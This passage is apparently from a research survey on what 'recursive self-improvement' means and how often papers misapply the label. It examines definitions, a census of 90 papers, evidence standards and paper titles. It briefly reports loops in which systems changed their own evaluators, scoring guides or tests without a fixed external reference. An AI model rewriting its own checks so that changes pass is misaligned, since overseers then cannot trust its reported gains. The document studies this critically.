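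Several definitions of recursive self-improvement are broad enough to cover such cases. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes an AI system that creates a better AI system, which in turn creates a better one. *From AGI to ASI* starts from AI that helps with its own research and development. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the process can run through a research system made up of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, and doesn't require a single program that rewrites itself.

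The reply is to assess the whole development process, whose retained state S includes the company's code, data, experimental results and trained models. The repaired script is part of that state, so it survives when the agent's session ends. The case then meets the persistence requirement, but the system that improves is the development process, not the agent that wrote the repair. People are also part of this process, so a claim that it improves *itself* should state what they contributed.

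Widening the system this way makes the claim harder to support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that greater AI participation doesn't by itself show sustained recursive improvement, and that changing one component doesn't necessarily improve general research ability. In the example, the script might save a day of training without making the next model any better at research.

Faster progress isn't decisive evidence either. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved in one year by as much as would previously have taken two, according to Salvaggio. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance with code development, but with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR found most useful. If the estimate is right, AI is helping to produce its successors faster. That doesn't show that each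 successor needs less work to produce the next comparable improvement, which is Sunehag's condition for recursion.

In an invented example, one improvement takes 100 days of computing on a standard machine and ten days of a researcher's time. The next comparable improvement takes 300 days of computing and two days of the researcher's time, with enough machines to run the computation in parallel. If the researcher's time was the bottleneck, the second improvement arrives sooner, although it needs much more work in total. Sunehag's condition would fail if the work counted was mainly computation, but would hold if it was only human effort. Anyone making a claim about the whole process therefore has to state which resource they are measuring.

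### What each label should require

There is a strong case for requiring a lasting gain before calling a model, an agent or a larger system "self-improving". The requirement separates gains that can accumulate from gains that the system must produce again each time, and it helps a safety reviewer determine whether later versions may inherit a change. Both reasons hold despite the objections. The dispute about answers is over what the word describes, and the cases of long runs and research successors require drawing a clear boundary or treating a larger system as the thing that improves.

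The threshold for calling a method self-improving should be L1 on Han and colleagues' scale, where a later independent attempt benefits from something the system retained. A saved change with no benefit would count as self-modification. Another term that does not imply a benefit is "self-evolution", which Han and colleagues use for changes that a system generates from experience and keeps for later use.

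The gain need not be permanent. An online image classifier that improves over a stream of 50,000 pictures is self-improving within that stream, even if its operators restore the original weights at the end. Full autonomy also seems unnecessary. An agent that proposes a change, tests it and waits for a person to approve it has still contributed to its own improvement. If a person improves an agent by rewriting its instructions, however, the agent has not improved itself. Lin and colleagues' condition is useful for defining the scope of a security survey, but when using the general term, it is better to report autonomy separately, as Gong and colleagues do.

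Methods that only improve the current answer can keep more specific names, such as self-correction or self-refinement. A survey can still discuss them alongside persistent methods, particularly when their outputs become training data, because the requirement only limits what an author may claim about a system.

A method must produce a lasting gain to count as "recursively self-improving", but that is far from sufficient. Each round must also leave something that contributes to the next improvement. Self-Refine is recursive in a programmer's sense, because every new draft starts from the previous draft and the model's comments on it. It doesn't meet this condition, though, because it only carries forward a better answer to one task, and the procedure that improves the answer stays the same.

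*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the stricter idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on "seed AI" in the 2000s, which required self-improvement to expand a system's capacity to improve, beyond its performance on tasks. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) expresses a related condition as an operator:

A′ = I(A, D, B)

Here A is the agent, D is its recorded experience and B is the budget. The procedure I turns these into a new agent, A′. The process is recursive when accepted changes alter this procedure or the range of candidates it can search, so that later proposals come from a different distribution. The paper explicitly excludes an agent that repeats a fixed reflection prompt.

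This condition rules out Self-Refine and Reflexion, but it may be too broad. Almost any new tool changes the range of programs a self-editing agent can write, and the new distribution of proposals could be worse than the old one. The condition identifies a recursive mechanism, roughly L2, but does not establish whether the recursion helps. A paper that describes its system as recursively self-improving should therefore show both a retained gain and a retained change to the process that produces later gains. If it also claims that the system has become better at improving, it needs the controlled comparison at L3.

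Requiring heritability adds little to the first label and more to the second. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) treats inheritance as a separate property of an update. It describes a robot as a series of generations, each consisting of the state retained after a round of work. A change becomes the starting point for later behaviour only if the next generation inherits it. When the same agent continues with a new note in its memory, the next generation is the old agent plus the note. If the agent loads the note and performs better because of it, the gain is already heritable, so a separate heritability condition would exclude nothing.

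A self-improving agent can lose some of its gains when developers replace part of the system. For example, an agent might train an adapter for its language model and write a playbook of useful strategies, both of which persist from task to task. If the developers install a model with a different architecture, the adapter no longer fits, but the new model can still read the playbook. The adapter made the old agent self-improving, even though its gain ends with that model.

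STaR's gains pass from round to round through the training set, not through the weights. Anyone who checked only whether the weights carry over would miss these gains.

A recursive process depends on these transfers because a later version can build only on what reaches it. A method should therefore be called "recursively self-improving" only if its gains persist within each version and pass from one version to the next, across all the versions the claim covers. If the new model in the example cannot use the adapter and gets no benefit from the playbook, improvement starts again from the new model, however well the old agent had learned to do its work.

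## How often is the label misapplied?

How often the label is misapplied depends on who applied it. Authors may call a loop recursive when it only revises the current answer, which is a mistake under any definition that requires the system to retain something afterward. They may also call a method self-improving but state that its effect ends with the task, which can mislead someone who sees only the title. In other cases, the authors may have used neither term, and the label may be applied only in a later survey. Counting these cases requires checking both what each system does and how its original paper describes it.

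### Ninety systems that their authors call recursive

The census by Chen, Zhu and Zheng provides the most direct evidence on the word "recursive". On 17 October 2026 they searched titles and abstracts on the preprint server arXiv for "recursive self-improvement", or a close variant, and found 173 records. They kept papers that ran a loop that used an AI system's outputs, evaluations or experience "to propose and retain changes", tested the result and claimed an improvement. They excluded surveys, position papers and pure theory, and kept benchmark papers only if they included their own improving system, which left 114 papers. In 90 of these, the title, abstract or introduction described the paper's own loop or system as recursively self-improving. The other 24 used the idea only as motivation, for example by describing the work as a step towards it.

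Four of the 90 made only task-local corrections, meaning changes to the current answer or course of action. If misapplying the label means calling a within-episode loop recursive, the rate in this group is about 4%.

The eligibility rule may have lowered this number, since a loop that discards everything after the task does not retain changes in the usual sense. The rule still admitted four such papers, and the coding scheme has a category for them. It probably did not exclude many others, because most of the excluded records were theory, surveys, benchmarks, position papers or analyses. Chen, Zhu and Zheng rejected two records for having no evaluated improvement loop and four for using the phrase in an unrelated sense. If all six had been within-episode loops labeled recursive, the count would be ten of 96.

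They do not name the four papers, but readers can infer from their tables that one is *SAHOO*, a 2026 paper. They grade each paper's evidence from E0 to E4 and never give a task-local study more than E2. *SAHOO* has an E2, although the tests they record for it would otherwise earn an E3.

The figure of four is also uncertain because of how the census was coded. An AI assistant read each paper and proposed codes, and a human then independently coded a random sample of 30. They disagreed about whether changes persisted in one of the 30 papers, which is a large error rate for a category that makes up about one paper in 23.

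Other definitions give much higher counts from the same 90 papers:

| Reason for rejecting the label | Papers, out of 90 |
|---|---|
| The loop corrects only the current task | 4 |
| The loop improves something separate from the system that runs it | 13 |
| The authors claim only a better final system | 36 |
| The authors do not claim a better improver | 64 |

The rows overlap. The second row concerns the word "self" and covers systems that improve something other than themselves. An example would be an agent that kept rewriting a warehouse's scheduling program, improving the schedule without changing the agent. In another 25 papers, the loop changes a component that the system then uses, and in 52 it changes the system directly.

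The last two rows count claims, and a system can revise its improver without its authors claiming that the improver got better. The definition recommended in the previous section requires a system to retain both a gain and a change to the process that produces later gains. The published totals do not show how many of the 90 meet it.

### Does the evidence support the label?

Authors can describe their loop accurately without showing that it improves anything. Of the 90 papers, 54 (60%) tested the final system on tasks that had not been used to choose changes, versions or settings. Only 20 (22%) ran the whole loop at least twice and evaluated the results on tasks that had not guided it. Most of the others reported one run or did not give the number of runs.

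The 60% figure is probably too high. When the human coder and the AI-assisted first pass disagreed, a third reader chose between their codes without knowing whose were whose, and sided with the human in 174 of 177 cases. Of the 22 self-described recursive systems in the random sample, 45% used properly held-out tasks and 14% evaluated repeated runs, according to the corrected codes. Nobody individually checked most of the codes for papers outside the sample.

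The gap is widest for claims about the improver. Of the 26 papers that claim a better improver, 23 report a related comparison, and the proposed method does better in 22 of those. But only four compare an earlier and a later improver from the same starting system on a matched budget, which is necessary to distinguish a better improver from an easier starting point. These are the papers on STOP, MetaRSI, a drawing system called Sivia, and MASS, in which one model acts as agent, evaluator and optimiser. Another three use the same starting system but don't state that the budgets matched, and seven compare a loop whose improver can change with one whose improver is frozen. Nine make some other comparison, and three make none. Two other papers, including the one on AIDE², report the matched comparison but don't claim a better improver.

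These percentages measure how often a reader has to take the label on trust, not how often it is misused, because a system may have improved even when the test is missing. That trust is sometimes misplaced. For 26 of the 90 papers, the coders could compare progress on the tasks that guided the loop with results on an outside test, and in 22 of those the authors reported a gain that carried over only partly or not at all. This proportion is weak evidence about the other 64 papers, because authors who report both scores may do so after noticing a problem, and because some of the failures concerned a baseline or a discarded variant.

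The Mendel Gödel Machine, a self-modifying coding agent, is one of the milder cases, since it also improved on held-out benchmarks. Its accuracy rose 42.4 points, from 50.8% to 93.2%, on the 60 tasks used in its evolution, but its gains on two held-out benchmarks were only 10.0 and 13.3 points.

### Authors who state the limits

Some authors use the term but immediately qualify it. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) has "towards recursive self-improvement" in its title but states that the system does not yet achieve it. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) reports that an AI system ran the later training of a 30-billion-parameter model without human help, but does not present this as evidence of recursive self-improvement. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) describes a loop that ran for 123 rounds and kept accepting changes that had passed its tests, although the robot never succeeded at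 its target task. People had to repair the control software about twice for every new skill the loop accepted. This paper is one of the 90, although its abstract would not mislead readers.

Other papers qualify their claims late or not at all. *HELIX* (2026) claims in its title that a model and its harness will evolve together, but states in its limitations section that the researchers did not train an updated model. *Redwood* (2026), about an AI-designed chip, presents a qualitative example as an early demonstration of recursive self-improvement but does not measure the improvement loop.

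Chen, Zhu and Zheng tried to count such cases by comparing the scope that each paper's title, abstract and introduction suggest with what the researchers tested. They found a gap in 30% of the 90 papers, but in 55% of the human-coded sample. This is their least reliable measure. The two initial codings agreed on only 53% of papers, little better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The measure also counts statements of motivation, so an introduction that discusses where the field is heading can create a gap without making a false claim about the system.

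The census covers only papers that use the recursive phrase, so it cannot show how often authors misuse "self-improving" on its own. It also misses well-known work that doesn't use the phrase, including the Darwin Gödel Machine. The census reflects a recent surge in the phrase's use, since researchers posted 106 of the 173 records on or after 1 September 2026, less than seven weeks before the search.

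### Why the map of 1,250 papers gives no misuse rate

In July 2026, Chen, Wang and Qu covered a wider literature of 1,250 papers posted since 2024. They assigned 393 papers (31%) to improvement during deployment, 340 to training on a model's own data or rewards, 318 to evaluators, 139 to automated research and 60 to theory, limits and safety. They also judged nearly all of the 1,250 to be "bounded self-refinement". Neither the 31% nor the "nearly all" measures how often the label is misapplied.

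The deployment category mixes temporary and lasting changes. It includes Self-Refine, which keeps nothing after the task, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of rewritten agents. Chen, Wang and Qu explain that these effects last for different lengths of time, but they do not count the papers of each kind. They report 87 papers on test-time training in one part of their collection, but that number doesn't show how many describe lasting changes, because some test-time training discards its weight updates after each input and some carries them forward. The figure of 393 is not an upper limit on within-episode methods either, because a paper about evaluators may describe a check on a single answer.

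The sorting was also too coarse for this purpose. Papers in the main collection started in the category of the search that found them, and keyword rules applied to titles and abstracts then moved 89 of them. One annotator made the assignments and corrections. It is often unclear from an abstract when a system clears its memory. Reflexion's abstract, for example, mentions a memory buffer that helps the agent in "subsequent trials", but a reader has to look further to learn that these are trials at the same task.

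The proportions also partly reflect the searches. Chen, Wang and Qu added 379 papers on topics that their first searches had missed, and estimate that about one in seven of these was only marginally relevant. Most importantly, they did not record whether each paper used the term "self-improving", so their map can't be used to calculate a misuse rate, which requires the total number of papers that use the label.

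Despite its name, "bounded self-refinement" includes lasting changes judged by a fixed external standard as well as within-episode correction. Open-ended recursive self-improvement, as Chen, Wang and Qu define it, has no such standard. In the census, the system changed its own evaluator, scoring guide or tests in 14 of the 90 papers, and eight of those reported no fixed external reference to control the changes. Under this definition, at most eight papers would therefore qualify as open-ended, and the recursive label would be too loose for at least 82, compared with the four (4%) counted as misapplied above.

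### What the original papers called their methods

Self-consistency, Self-Refine and Reflexion are standard examples in surveys of self-improvement, but the original papers mostly describe them in narrower terms. Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency as "a new decoding strategy", meaning a way of getting an answer out of a model. They also compared it to a "self-ensemble", because one model supplies all the votes, and stressed that it needs no additional training. Their abstract, introduction and method description do not use the word "self-improvement".

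Madaan and colleagues did not use "self-improvement" in the corresponding parts of the Self-Refine paper either, but their wording was less exact. They write in the introduction that a model can often "improve its own output", which matches the name of the method. In the abstract, however, they write that models such as GPT-4 can be "further improved at test-time", as if the model itself got better. They add that the method needs no additional training, so a careful reader would not expect a lasting change to the weights.

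Reflexion is a less clear case. Shinn and colleagues wrote that reflections "assist the Actor in self-improvement", where the actor is the model that attempts the task, and they called the memory "persistent". They use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which each attempt is an episode, so a note kept for the next attempt does persist across episodes. By the definitions used here, "self-improvement" is too strong, because the notes serve only one task. But the word describes one component's role in the middle of the paper and does not appear in the title or abstract, which present the method as "verbal reinforcement learning".

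The same paper provides an early example of researchers applying the label to someone else's method. Its review of related work refers to Self-Refine's "self-evaluation and self-improvement steps", which Madaan and colleagues had called feedback and refinement.

Later surveys went further in applying the label. Chen, Wang and Qu cite Self-Refine as their example of "self-improvement" used to mean revising an output, although the opening sections of the Self-Refine paper use the term "refinement". *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* extends the label to self-consistency, as its broad definition allows. Another 2026 survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* by Hao Wu and colleagues, includes Reflexion among 20 works chosen to represent the ways systems update themselves. Because the surveys made these classifications, they don't show that the original authors overclaimed.

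Even the census is inconsistent about Reflexion. Its literature review cites Reflexion, Voyager and ExpeL to support the claim that agents can preserve reflections, skills and experience "across tasks". Yet when Chen, Zhu and Zheng coded the 20 works, they gave Reflexion an E2 despite recorded tests that would otherwise earn it an E3. As with *SAHOO*, this implies that they classified its changes as task-local.

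Authors also use the term for a distant goal. Chen, Wang and Qu quote Snell and colleagues, who call spending more computation at test time "a critical step towards building generally self-improving agents". Snell and colleagues don't claim in that sentence that the method itself makes a lasting improvement to the agent, but a survey that lists their paper under self-improvement can easily give that impression.

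### Ten titles and the reset test

Many people read only a paper's title, so titles are checked separately here. The sample is the ten papers from 2025 and 2026 with "self-improving" or "self-improvement" in the title among the first 83 works that Chen, Wang and Qu cite. Those 83 citations come mostly from the survey's introduction and its section on deployment. The label fits if something that the method changes survives the reset and can reach a later task. The verdicts are provisional because they rest on the survey's brief descriptions, except for the one on the Darwin Gödel Machine. Ten papers from one survey's reading list cannot give a rate for the field.

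Five of the ten appear to pass. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps its modified agents. *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories* (2026) turns reasoning that a model would normally discard into persistent memories. *SkillSmith* (2026) develops an agent's skills together with the tools they use. *Experience Graphs* (2026) stores the branching history of attempts, failures and repairs so that agents can search it later. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) removes unsafe patterns from the set of visual tokens a generator uses to build pictures, so the change should affect every later picture. Passing shows only that a change can last, and the survey's descriptions don't establish whether the change improves performance on later tasks.

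Three papers are hard to classify as either temporary correction or lasting improvement. Chen, Wang and Qu cite *Adaptive Self-Improvement LLM Agentic System for ML Library Development* (2025) as an example of using the same score to choose among answers, which is temporary, and to train the model afterwards, which lasts. *Ask, Don't Judge* (2026) replaces an overall verdict on an answer with a series of yes-or-no questions, which might improve one answer, or many if someone saves a better set of instructions. *Learning from Failure* (2026) has "inference-time self-improvement" in its subtitle, which suggests a temporary correction. But according to the survey, it turns a computer-using agent's failures into new example runs, which would count as a lasting change if the agent used them on later tasks.

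The remaining two papers use their titles to argue for a stricter standard. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (2025) is a position paper, so it has no system to test. It objects that current agents follow a fixed improvement procedure and can vary only what the procedure works on. *Repeated Post-Training Is Not Self-Improving* (2026) examines how companies train the same model again and again on new sets of preferences. The model keeps what it learned, but the process accumulates no knowledge about how to run the next round, which the paper calls "scientific amnesia". Under the threshold recommended in the previous section, a system that produced such lasting gains itself could be called self-improving, though not recursively self-improving, but the paper withholds even the weaker label.

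None of the ten papers is a clear case of a within-episode method with a misleading title. *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time* (Acikgoz et al.), discussed earlier, is such a case, but it is not one of the ten.
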